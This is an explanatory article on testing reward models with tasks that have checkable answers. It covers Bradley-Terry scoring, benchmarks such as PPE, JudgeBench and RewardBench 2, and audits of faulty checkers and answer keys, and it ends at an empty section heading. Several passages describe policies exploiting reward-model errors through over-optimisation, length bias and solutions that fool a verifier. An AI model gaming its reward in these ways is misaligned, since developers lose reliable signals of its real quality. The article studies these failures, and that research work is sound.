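# Judging reward models by tasks with checkable answers

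## What is a reward model, and why is there no answer key for judging one?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to represent how much people would want that response. AI developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which they adjust a language model, called the policy, to suit human judgements. A reward model is usually a language model too. Developers take one that has already learned to predict text and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number.

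Developers usually start by paying people to write good responses and training the policy to imitate them. But good responses are expensive to write, and as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, qualities such as politeness or creativity are hard to capture in a single correct response. People find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and votes for the better one, producing a preference pair.

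Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The rater voted for GPT-4's answer.

### From votes to scores

To turn votes into scores, developers mostly rely on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depend only on the gap between their scores:

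P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = score of A − score of B

Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82. These scores amount to a prediction that about 82 in 100 raters will choose the Ramaphosa answer.

Fitting the reward model means searching for parameters that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Each pair carries a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual vote. Here the rater chose Ramaphosa, so the penalty is small, about 0.20. If the rater had chosen Zuma, the penalty would have been 1.70, and the next adjustment would have pushed the two scores closer together. The scores encode how votes split, so if 100 raters voted on this pair and 82 chose Ramaphosa, the best-fitting gap between the scores would be about 1.5.

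Adding 100 to both scores in the formula leaves the probability unchanged, so a single score of 7 means nothing on its own. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend interpreting a reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it produces. Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, relies only on comparisons. It is the share of preference pairs in which the response labelled as better gets the higher score.

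### Two uses, and how both go wrong

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-N. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one at the top. The policy itself stays as it was. In reinforcement learning it changes: the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable in future. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, so that the quantity they maximise is

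average score − τ × (distance from the starting policy)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. τ sets the weight given to this distance.

The penalty is needed because reward model scores contain errors, and both best-of-N and reinforcement learning select for high scores whether or not the responses deserve them. With enough optimisation, higher scores start to go with responses that are worse by the true standard. This is called over-optimisation, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it. Collecting enough human votes to serve as the true standard would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and had it label 100,000 pairs. They trained other reward models on these labels,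 with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised against those models and tracked the gold model's score. It rose and then fell under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, the gold score followed the curve k(α − βk), which peaks at k = α/(2β), where k is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants for a given reward model. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using runs with N no higher than 1,000, then tested it on runs with N up to 60,000.

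Ordinary statistics explains part of the effect. If a score is true quality plus random error, then picking the highest score partly selects for lucky errors. When quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of the apparent gain is real. True quality still rises in this simple case, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, so the errors in their scores must not have fit this simple case. The KL penalty didn't solve the problem in their runs. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

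The researchers could see all of this only because they had chosen a gold model in advance to serve as the truth. A developer who trains on real human votes has no such model to check against.

### Why votes make a poor answer key

A reward model should capture intent, which is what the people the policy serves want from a response, all things considered. No dataset records intent, only votes. The obvious test is to hold back some votes and count how often the reward model's choice matches them.

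Raters also disagree with one another. For this reason, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the ceiling on accuracy for the older preference datasets at between 60 and 70 per cent. Estimates of the share of bad labels vary widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates it at about 4 per cent for HelpSteer, 39 per cent for HH-RLHF (a widely used set from Anthropic) and 48 per cent for SHP. The SHP figure would make its labels little better than coin tosses, so the exact values deserve some suspicion. But if a third of a test's labels were wrong, a reward model that judged every pair correctly would score 67 per cent, and a worse one that had learned the raters' habitual mistakes could beat it.

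More raters per pair would average out some of this, provided each rater has a stable preference to report. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives reason to doubt that they do. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and some praised the rejected response for its particular merits. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the page no longer showed the two responses side by side, and someone could miss a swap despite having had a real preference a minute earlier. About 40 per cent of participants also showed some awareness of the swaps. But participants overall agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56 per cent of the time, not far above chance.

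Wu then trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10 per cent of them lowered pairwise accuracy by less than one percentage point, a drop that few developers would investigate. With half of them reversed, best-of-N selection did no better than picking a response at random, as expected when the labels carry no signal, yet the reward model's scores kept rising as N grew. Those scores also correlated more strongly with response length than before. Raters can be swayed in similar ways, and Wu cites work in which changes in wording or display shifted their choices.

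Even with cleaner votes, a deeper objection would remain. The justification for reducing preferences to one number is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Under that theorem, a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy certain axioms. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists ways raters' preferences violate these conditions: they drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the choices are complex, and have many dimensions. A rater who likes one response for its accuracy and the other for its tact has to cast one vote, and the vote does not record the reason.

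### Borrowing an answer key

Some tasks have an answer key. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, call a task verifiable when its correctness "can be objectively measured against a definitive ground truth", as with a sum or a piece of code, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with creativity. Plainer terms are checkable and open-ended. On a checkable task, a fixed procedure called the checker marks the response by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against a set of tests.

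Tasks with checkable answers make it possible to test a reward model without relying on raters. A checker labels one response to a prompt correct and another incorrect, and the reward model passes if it scores the correct one higher. Disagreement between raters no longer limits the score a reward model can be expected to reach. Lambert and colleagues hold that when one answer is better for a factual or otherwise clear reason, a good reward model should choose it 100 per cent of the time. The South African question would work well in such a test. A checker with the right name on file would give the same label as the PRISM rater did. The polite reminder to consult a recent source would not affect the checker's label, whereas nobody can tell whether the name or the reminder decided the rater's choice.

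In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues tried to improve the results of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on grade-school mathematics. They had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model to predict the label. On new problems, they again sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the second model ranked highest. This improved results about as much as making the original model 30 times larger. They called the second model a verifier, but it would now be called a reward model, because it learned from examples and made mistakes. The checker was the comparison of each final answer with the correct one.

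Cobbe and colleagues made two observations that still matter. Some solutions reached the correct answer by flawed reasoning, and the checker passed them. Ranking more solutions helped only up to about 400 per problem, after which results got worse. They attributed this to the risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier. This was over-optimisation, which Gao and colleagues charted a year later. Cobbe and colleagues could measure the decline directly against the answer key, without a stand-in for the truth.

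### Where developers still need a reward model

For reasoning tasks that have a checker, developers increasingly conclude that the policy should not train on a learned score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable whenever possible. A checker gives the same score every time and takes almost no compute to run, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors the policy can exploit. The guide acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked, so a reward model is still useful there.

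Published training recipes follow this division. The StepFun Team's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a reward system with two parts. The first uses rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a model that judges whether the answer is correct for science and mathematics. The second, for everything else, is a generative reward model, which reasons in words before giving a verdict. It compares each response with a fixed reference response and outputs its confidence that the new one is better, which the system converts into a Bradley-Terry win rate. The system also penalises long responses and gives zero reward to any response with a fabricated citation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar split, with simple checkers for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek has replaced scalar reward models, which output only a number, with a generative one that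 uses written criteria. In *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), rules check format, length and tool calls, and a general language model scores responses for human preference.

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how Amazon trained its model of the same name. They order the stages of training largely by how easily the policy could game the reward. Mathematics and code come early and RLHF comes last, so that the least reliable reward has the least time to do harm. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent. The base model's developer reaches 60.3 per cent with its own version, and this is the only benchmark in the report on which Rufus-Air trails that version. One result proves little, but creative writing is the kind of task for which no checker exists.

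Developers therefore rely on learned reward models most for tasks without an answer key, but tests with checkable answers can't measure how well the models do on those tasks. The tests are still partly relevant to how reward models are used. A checker needs the answer in advance, and nobody has it when a user brings a new mathematics problem, so a reward model that ranks solutions well remains useful there, much as it was in 2021. Some researchers also expect skill at judging checkable answers to carry over to other tasks. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a language model as a judge with checkable rewards, then used its comparisons to guide a policy on open-ended instructions as well. They got better results than with scalar reward models.

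Whether a reward model's score on checkable tasks deserves the weight people give it depends on two things. The first is whether the labels are right, since a checker can pass bad reasoning or reject a good answer in an unfamiliar form. The second is whether the score predicts how well the model judges tasks that have no checkable answer. A reward model that reliably ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones may not be able to tell which of two condolence letters is better.

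## How is a checkable task turned into a test of a reward model?

Researchers take an existing benchmark for language models, have a model answer each question many times, mark the answers with the benchmark's checker, and count how often the reward model scores right answers above wrong ones. Most of the effort goes into preventing reward models from doing well on the test without recognising correct answers, for example by always preferring the longer one.

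*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this recipe for half of its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The other half is 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The researchers also trained language models with nine reward models to see whether scores on either half predict the results of that training.

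### Building the correctness half of PPE

The questions come from five benchmarks. MMLU-Pro contains college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four. MATH contains competition problems, and MBPP-Plus contains tasks that require writing a short Python function. IFEval contains instructions, and a program can check whether a response follows them.

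Frick and colleagues picked 500 prompts at random from each benchmark, or all of them if it had fewer, and had one model answer each prompt 32 times. They did this with four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and two small open ones, Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion). Each model got its own random draw of prompts. They used four models because one model's mistakes may be harder to spot than another's.

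The checkers then marked every response right or wrong. They searched the text for the chosen letter in multiple-choice questions and ran unit tests on code. Comparing answers to MATH problems character by character would mark 7/4 wrong when the key has 1¾, so Frick and colleagues used a symbolic solver that recognises equal values. On MBPP-Plus, some models wrote almost the same program 32 times, which leaves a reward model nothing to choose between. Telling the models to explain each part of the code in comments produced more variety. Some of the task descriptions were also ambiguous, so the researchers put a few test cases into the prompt as examples and kept the more extensive ones for marking.

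Frick and colleagues then dropped prompts whose 32 responses were all right or all wrong, because every reward model does equally well on them. With some exceptions, they also dropped prompts where fewer than 10 per cent or more than 90 per cent of the responses were right. These limits keep prompts with 4 to 28 right responses.

The upper limit removes questions that are too easy, and the lower limit removes those where the correct answers may be lucky guesses. A model guessing at random among ten options would get about three out of 32 right, but its reasoning would be nonsense, and it would be odd to require a reward model to prefer those three responses. The lower limit is less effective for GPQA, which has four options per question, because random guessing gets about eight out of 32 right, enough to keep the prompt in the test.

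They sampled 128 of the remaining prompts per model for each benchmark, or fewer where a model had too few left. The resulting set has 2,555 prompts, out of a possible 2,560, and 81,760 responses.

### Why use a model's own mistakes?

Frick and colleagues chose not to produce wrong answers by damaging correct solutions or telling a model to make mistakes, though this would have been less work. Planted errors may not look like the errors a policy makes by itself, and a reward model could do well by spotting the tampering. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report some evidence for this concern in *RewardBench 2*. For a set of factual questions, they collected wrong responses from models answering normally and from models told to insert subtle errors. Reward models were worse at catching the normal mistakes, so a test made up of planted errors would overstate how well they perform.

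Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, give three reasons for taking both responses from the same model. If the right answer comes from a strong model and the wrong one from a weak model, the wrong one may be too easy to pick out. Models also have recognisable styles, so a judge can choose by style rather than content. And LLM judges (general language models prompted to compare responses) tend to favour their own writing. Malik and colleagues found a slight version of this in reward models. On 977 prompts answered by eight models, reward models ranked responses from the language model they were built on, or from its close relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models did.

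Using one model also matches how developers use reward models. In best-of-N and in reinforcement learning, the reward model compares responses from a single policy, which are often very similar. But as Tan and colleagues acknowledge, a test made from one model's failures is likely to be unusually hard for that model. PPE uses four models, which spreads this problem among them.

Sampling from one model doesn't remove every shortcut. PPE includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which evidently favours longer responses, since it agreed with human voters only 6 per cent of the time when they preferred the shorter one. It agrees with 59.8 per cent of the votes overall, ahead of five real reward models. On the correctness half it scores 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, which counts in the design's favour. But it scores only 31 per cent on MBPP-Plus, so wrong programs there tend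 to be longer than right ones. A rule that always chose the shorter program would score about 69 per cent, and only one of the other 15 entries in the results did better.

### Three ways to keep score

Pairwise accuracy is the simplest measure. Frick and colleagues compute it on five pairs of responses for each prompt, with one right and one wrong response in each pair. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent. They included it partly because LLM judges can't easily compare 32 responses at once.

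Another measure treats the reward model as a classifier that labels every response scoring above a threshold as correct. Raising the threshold means accepting fewer wrong responses but also fewer correct ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of correct responses accepted against the share of wrong responses accepted, for every possible threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. On a single prompt, the AUC is therefore pairwise accuracy over all the pairs instead of five.

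Raw scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so Frick and colleagues rescale the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1 before drawing the curve. This fix is crude because the top response to every prompt gets a 1, even when all 32 raw scores were almost the same.

The best-of-K curve comes closest to how people use reward models. For each K from 1 to 32, it gives

E[ g( argmax R(s) ) ], where s ranges over K responses drawn at random

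R(s) is the reward model's score for response s, and argmax picks the response with the highest score. The checker g returns 1 if that response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the average over random draws. At K = 1 the draw contains only one response, so the curve starts at the policy's success rate. A perfect reward model would pick a right response whenever the draw contained one. Its curve would reach 1 at K = 32, because every prompt in the set has at least one right response.

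Frick and colleagues summarise each curve by its highest point, its value at K = 32, and the average squared gap between the response picked and the best one available. The highest point can mislead because the curve starts at the success rate of a random pick, so even a terrible reward model scores at least that much. This is probably why the length baseline and the reward model Nemotron-4-340B-Reward have almost the same best-of-K figure on MBPP-Plus, 0.568 and 0.567, although the baseline picks the right program in 31 per cent of pairs and Nemotron in 49 per cent. The value at K = 32 is more revealing, because a value below the peak means over-optimisation. On MBPP-Plus, many of the curves fell as K grew.

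### Four responses, marked in two ways

Pairwise accuracy and AUC can stay the same while the best-of-4 result changes. In this example, a reward model gives four responses the scores 2.1, 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3. If the checker marks them wrong, right, right, wrong, there are four ways to pair a right response with a wrong one. Both right responses score higher than the wrong one at 0.3 and lower than the wrong one at 2.1, so pairwise accuracy is 0.5. If the marks are instead right, wrong, wrong, right, the response at 2.1 scores higher than both wrong responses and the one at 0.3 scores lower than both, so pairwise accuracy is again 0.5. The AUC is also 0.5 in both cases. But best-of-4 returns the response that scored 2.1, which is wrong in the first case and right in the second.

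The whole best-of-K curve can be worked out by listing every possible draw:

| Marks, from highest score to lowest | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, right, right, wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| right, wrong, wrong, right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

The two curves are identical up to K = 2 because the success rate of best-of-2 depends only on the probability p that a single response is right and the pairwise accuracy A (the probability that a right response outscores a wrong one). Best-of-2 succeeds if both responses are right, or if only one is right and it scores higher, which has probability p² + 2p(1 − p)A. The gain over a single response is therefore p(1 − p)(2A − 1), so a second sample helps only if pairwise accuracy is above 0.5.

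It doesn't settle what happens with many samples, as Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. With a large N, the winner comes from the extreme top end of the scores, so what counts is whether the very highest scores go to right or to wrong responses. Suppose that both sets of scores follow normal distributions, and that right responses score higher on average but wrong ones vary more. Best-of-N then improves at first, but as N grows the wrong responses take over and accuracy falls towards zero. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong score catches up with the best right score at around

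N* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose right responses have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones have a mean of 0. If the wrong scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, pairwise accuracy is 71 per cent and N* is about 7. If their standard deviation is 1.25, pairwise accuracy is 73 per cent and N* is about 3,000. The true crossings come later, because the formula overestimates the highest of a limited number of scores. Still, two reward models with nearly the same pairwise accuracy can start to fail at very different numbers of responses. A curve that stops at K = 32 will miss some of these failures. Cobbe and colleagues saw their results decline only after about 400 solutions per problem.

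### How other benchmarks differ

Lambert and colleagues introduced RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse response, in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Most of the material comes from earlier work, including the chat pairs, which were taken from existing benchmarks and had their labels checked by hand. Other pairs test whether the reward model scores a refusal higher when the request should be refused. The checkable answers are mainly in the reasoning category, which includes pairs of correct and buggy programs.

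According to Malik and colleagues, RM-Bench, also from 2024, reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the responses. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a reward model notices small differences in content and isn't swayed by style. RM-Bench introduces style differences on purpose, so a reward model that favors polished writing should lose points. PPE instead tries to avoid these differences by sampling both responses from one model.

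JudgeBench is closer to PPE. Tan and colleagues built it to test LLM judges, but they also ran reward models on it. They sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o and kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, reasoning that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on code.

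JudgeBench's automatic checkers sometimes marked a correct answer wrong over a small formatting slip, so a judge could pick the response labelled correct from the formatting alone. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers as well, and dropped any answer on which it and the checker disagreed. LLM judges are also sensitive to which response comes first, so JudgeBench shows each judge every pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as a failure. A judge that guessed at random each time would pass only a quarter of the pairs. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so order makes no difference and random guessing would still pass half the pairs.

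RewardBench 2 uses groups of four responses instead of pairs, with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25 per cent. The reward model has to place the right response above all three others. A model that wins each comparison 80 per cent of the time will pass between 51 per cent of the groups, if the three results are independent, and 80 per cent, if they always agree. LLM judges can take the test by picking the best of the four or by rating each one separately from 1 to 10, and Malik and colleagues report whichever gives the better score. The judges often gave several responses the same rating, and tied responses shared the credit.

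The bigger change is that about 70 per cent of the prompts are unpublished questions that real users put to chatbots. Malik and colleagues object that PPE takes its questions from benchmarks that developers also use to evaluate their finished models, so the two kinds of result aren't independent. Frick and colleagues accept that leaks are a real possibility, and point out that anyone can rerun their procedure on a newer benchmark. JudgeBench partly avoids the problem by drawing on LiveBench, which adds new questions every month. But a new question from a real user usually has no answer key, so Malik and colleagues had to find other ways to decide which response was right.

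### Who decides what is right in RewardBench 2?

RewardBench 2 has six subsets, and the labels come about differently in each.

| Subset | Prompts | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt; no further check |
| Factuality | 475 | Two LLM judges have to agree |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies written criteria; people check every example |
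| Math | 183 | Majority vote among models' answers; people check every example |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | A program checks the response; people check every example |
| Ties | 102 | People check the answers by hand |

Only Precise Instruction Following has a checker in the full sense. Malik and colleagues take a user's question and add a constraint that a program can test. For example, one question about the root meaning of "politics" comes with the constraint that every sentence must end with an emoji. The question can be new and have no answer key, because the program only checks the constraint. However, a response might satisfy the constraint and be worse in every other way, which makes it unclear whether a reward model should prefer it. To keep quality roughly level, Malik and colleagues took all four responses from the same model. They also removed constraints that tend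 to ruin the text, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, and read every example to make sure that obeying the constraint hadn't spoiled the answer.

For Math, they sampled five responses from each of eight models and took the most common answer as correct. They used a small language model to decide which responses matched that answer, because users' questions don't come in a standard format and answers differ in rounding, units and length. This wasn't reliable either, so they checked every example by hand. One question asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right response calls it acute and scalene, while the three wrong ones call it obtuse because 80° is supposedly more than 90°. Checking a question like this by hand is about as reliable as using an answer key.

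The labels for factuality are less reliable because they depend on the judgement of language models. Malik and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort responses into accurate and inaccurate ones, then put together groups of four based on its verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate response in each group. The researchers discarded the groups where the two models disagreed, around 30 per cent, and spot-checked the rest. This process doesn't filter out mistakes that both models make.

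The verdicts also seem less stable than agreement between two judges suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had endorsed the label of every group kept in the subset. Yet when Malik and colleagues tested it as a judge on that subset, it chose the labelled response only 73.3 per cent of the time. The difference presumably comes from how they put the question, in which case the labels also depend on how it was put.

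RewardBench 2 tests accuracy in the sense that each group of responses includes a response labelled correct, but a program decided the label for only 160 of its 1,865 prompts, about 9 per cent. These prompts count for somewhat more than that in the final score, because it is a plain average of the scores on six subsets.

### Tests built in 2026

Researchers still use these benchmarks regularly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses PPE, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, among others, to evaluate a new kind of reward model, and *JudgeProfile* (2026) runs current LLM judges on JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. But the responses in PPE come from four models released in 2024, three of which were small even then, and today's policies make different mistakes. Researchers who want to know how well a reward model judges their own policy's responses often build a small test themselves.

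*MARTI-MARS²* (2026), a study of code generation with several cooperating models, includes one set of 150 solutions that the models wrote before training and another of 60 that they wrote afterwards, all with known outcomes. A reward model that did well on the first set and badly on the second would be getting less accurate as the policy changed, which a fixed benchmark can't detect.

The usual test for mathematics is plain best-of-N on problems with known answers. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), six language models answer the problems in MATH500, a subset of MATH, and each reward model picks from 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 responses. PPE stops well short of 128. The main results are averaged over the five values of N, so they don't show whether accuracy keeps rising with N or peaks early and falls.

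Newer code benchmarks rely less on running the programs. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) object that the code pairs in earlier reward-model benchmarks all matched a correct Python solution with a buggy one, drawn from a few old and elementary problem sets. Unit tests also need code that runs without outside dependencies, and such code is rare. Their Themis-CodeRewardBench has about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages and covers speed, memory use, readability and security as well as correctness. Some labels come from running the code. Others come from changes programmers made to real projects on GitHub, and these labels depend on a person's judgment that the new version was better. *Aletheia* (2026), which tests how well models pick the best of several programs, found the same trends on Themis-CodeRewardBench and RM-Bench as in its own experiments.

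Even with an answer key, a program may not be able to tell whether an answer is correct. *HSRM* (2026) describes a typical procedure for mathematics. A program extracts the final answer, standardizes its formatting and compares it with the key. If the case is still ambiguous, an LLM judge that can see the correct answer decides.

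## How often are the gold labels wrong?

The error rate depends heavily on the material. Rule-based checkers reject roughly one in ten correct answers to standard mathematics problems, while physicists who reviewed one advanced physics benchmark found defects in 60 per cent of its questions. These rates don't apply directly to preference pairs, because the effect of a wrong mark depends on its cause.

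If a checker rejects a correct answer because of its notation, and that answer is paired with an accepted one, both responses are right and the label is arbitrary. If a checker accepts a faulty program, the pair may contain two wrong responses. A wrong answer key does more damage because it can reverse the label, marking the response that repeats the key's mistake as right and the correct one as wrong.

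### Correct answers that the checker rejects

A checker's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three popular rule-based mathematics checkers on answers from a strong open reasoning model. All three had a precision above 99 per cent, but recall fell as low as 78 per cent on Skywork-OR1, a set of hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checker errors, puts average recall at 86 to 93 per cent for mathematics but only 35 to 58 per cent for general science questions.

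*TinyV* (2025) examined answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected, and counted a rejection as mistaken only if two language models both judged the answer correct. For one source of problems, more than half of the rejections were mistaken. The main cause was ordinary words in the answer key or the response, which the rules couldn't match.

*Checking the Checkers* also reports an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5 per cent were correct. This is compatible with a recall of 86 per cent, because the share of rejected responses that are correct also depends on how often the policy is right. If a policy answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a checker with 86 per cent recall rejects about 11 of those 80 answers along with the 20 wrong ones, so about 36 per cent of the rejected answers are correct. If the policy answers only half the questions correctly, the figure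 is 12 per cent. The same checker therefore produces more pairs whose rejected response is correct as the policy improves.

Filtering out easy prompts can make label errors more common. PPE drops a prompt as too easy if the checker accepts more than 28 of its 32 responses. Suppose all 32 responses are correct, but the checker rejects 14 per cent of correct answers. It will typically reject four or five of them, so the prompt stays in the test, and every response labelled wrong is actually correct.

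The symbolic solver that Frick and colleagues used for MATH guards against this where answers are pure mathematics, but many answers aren't. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3 per cent of the mathematics problems in a set of real exam questions had a single numerical answer that rules could check. Across a wider range of subjects, the figure was 45.4 per cent.

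The usual remedy is to have a language model compare the response with the key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that this raised recall from 84 to 92 per cent on one dataset, but that some responses could cause the model to accept a wrong answer. Su and colleagues found that two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, agreed closely when both had an expert's answer to compare with (kappa above 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). However, two models can make the same mistake. The practical gain from model-based checking may be modest. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that replacing a rule-based checker with model-based ones for science and mathematics made the trained policy perform 2.0 per cent better on average.

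### Tests that miss bugs, and tests that are too strict

Code tests can also make the opposite error and accept a wrong program. The 2023 EvalPlus study measured this by giving HumanEval, a standard set of short Python tasks, about 80 times as many tests. Models' pass rates fell by up to 29 per cent. MBPP-Plus, the code benchmark in PPE, comes from the same project, so its tests are more thorough than the original MBPP's.

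Adding tests creates a different problem, since each new test may check for something the instructions never mentioned. If a task says to sort a list but doesn't give the order, a program that sorts in descending order will fail a test written for ascending order. Frick and colleagues added example tests to the MBPP-Plus prompts, which show the policy the intended reading. But the examples only clarify the points they cover, and some of the remaining tests may still depend on details that neither the instructions nor the examples specify.

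Careful curation doesn't reliably remove wrong labels. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real problems in public software projects, and experts curated its Verified version in 2024 because the original had defects. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites later audits of software benchmarks that found more defects. OpenAI, which introduced the Verified version, has since said it no longer considers it a measure of frontier coding ability.

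### Wrong answer keys

MMLU is an older multiple-choice benchmark and the forerunner of the MMLU-Pro questions in PPE. An estimated 6.5 per cent or so of its questions contain an error, based on MMLU-Redux, a re-annotation of part of the benchmark. Answer keys for harder questions seem to be less accurate. FutureHouse, a research organisation, concluded in 2025 that about 30 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-written questions, were probably wrong.

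In the most thorough audit of this kind, Ansari and colleagues had physicists review questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists saw only questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The model was at fault on 12 of these 250 questions. On 95, its answer was correct but the grader had rejected it. On the other 143, the question or the reference solution was defective.

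The 250 questions were ones the model appeared to fail, so these proportions don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. But the number of questions in each set is known, which gives a minimum rate for the four benchmarks. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the physicists reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them, so those rates are direct estimates.

| Benchmark | Questions | Defective | Share defective | Correct answer rejected by grader |
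|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 13 | at least 13% | 40 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 18 | at least 18% | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 26 | at least 26% | 48 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 86 | at least 43% | 4 |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | 38% | unknown |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | 60% | unknown |

PHYBench and PRISM-Physics use rule-based graders, which explains the high numbers in the last column. On one PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grader compares their form and gave the model zero.

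Some defective questions leave out an assumption rather than having a wrong key. One CritPt question required an energy to three decimal places but didn't specify which of two conventions to use, and their results differ by a factor of four. A checker would still label every response, but the label would partly depend on whether the policy had guessed the author's convention.

Even specialists make mistakes when writing a new answer key in their own field. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists, many of whom adapted a problem from one of their own recent papers. To avoid having a language model decide whether two formulas were equivalent, the researchers supplied values for the physical quantities and asked for numerical answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to get several problems wrong, but the experts rechecked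 their solutions and found subtle mistakes. After they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case, and its final score with web access was 49 out of 50. Two other prompts had left a convention open, so the researchers widened the key to accept the choices they had seen.

The experts looked again because a strong model had disagreed with them. With a weaker model, the same errors would probably have gone unnoticed. Suppose 5 per cent of the keys in a benchmark are wrong. If a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, only about 7 per cent of the answers marked wrong are in fact correct. If it answers 98 per cent correctly, the figure is about 71 per cent.

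Audits that start from a model's failures also miss some wrong labels. If the model's answer matches an error in the key, the checker accepts the answer and nobody reviews it. These errors matter most for a reward model, because the accepted response is wrong.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

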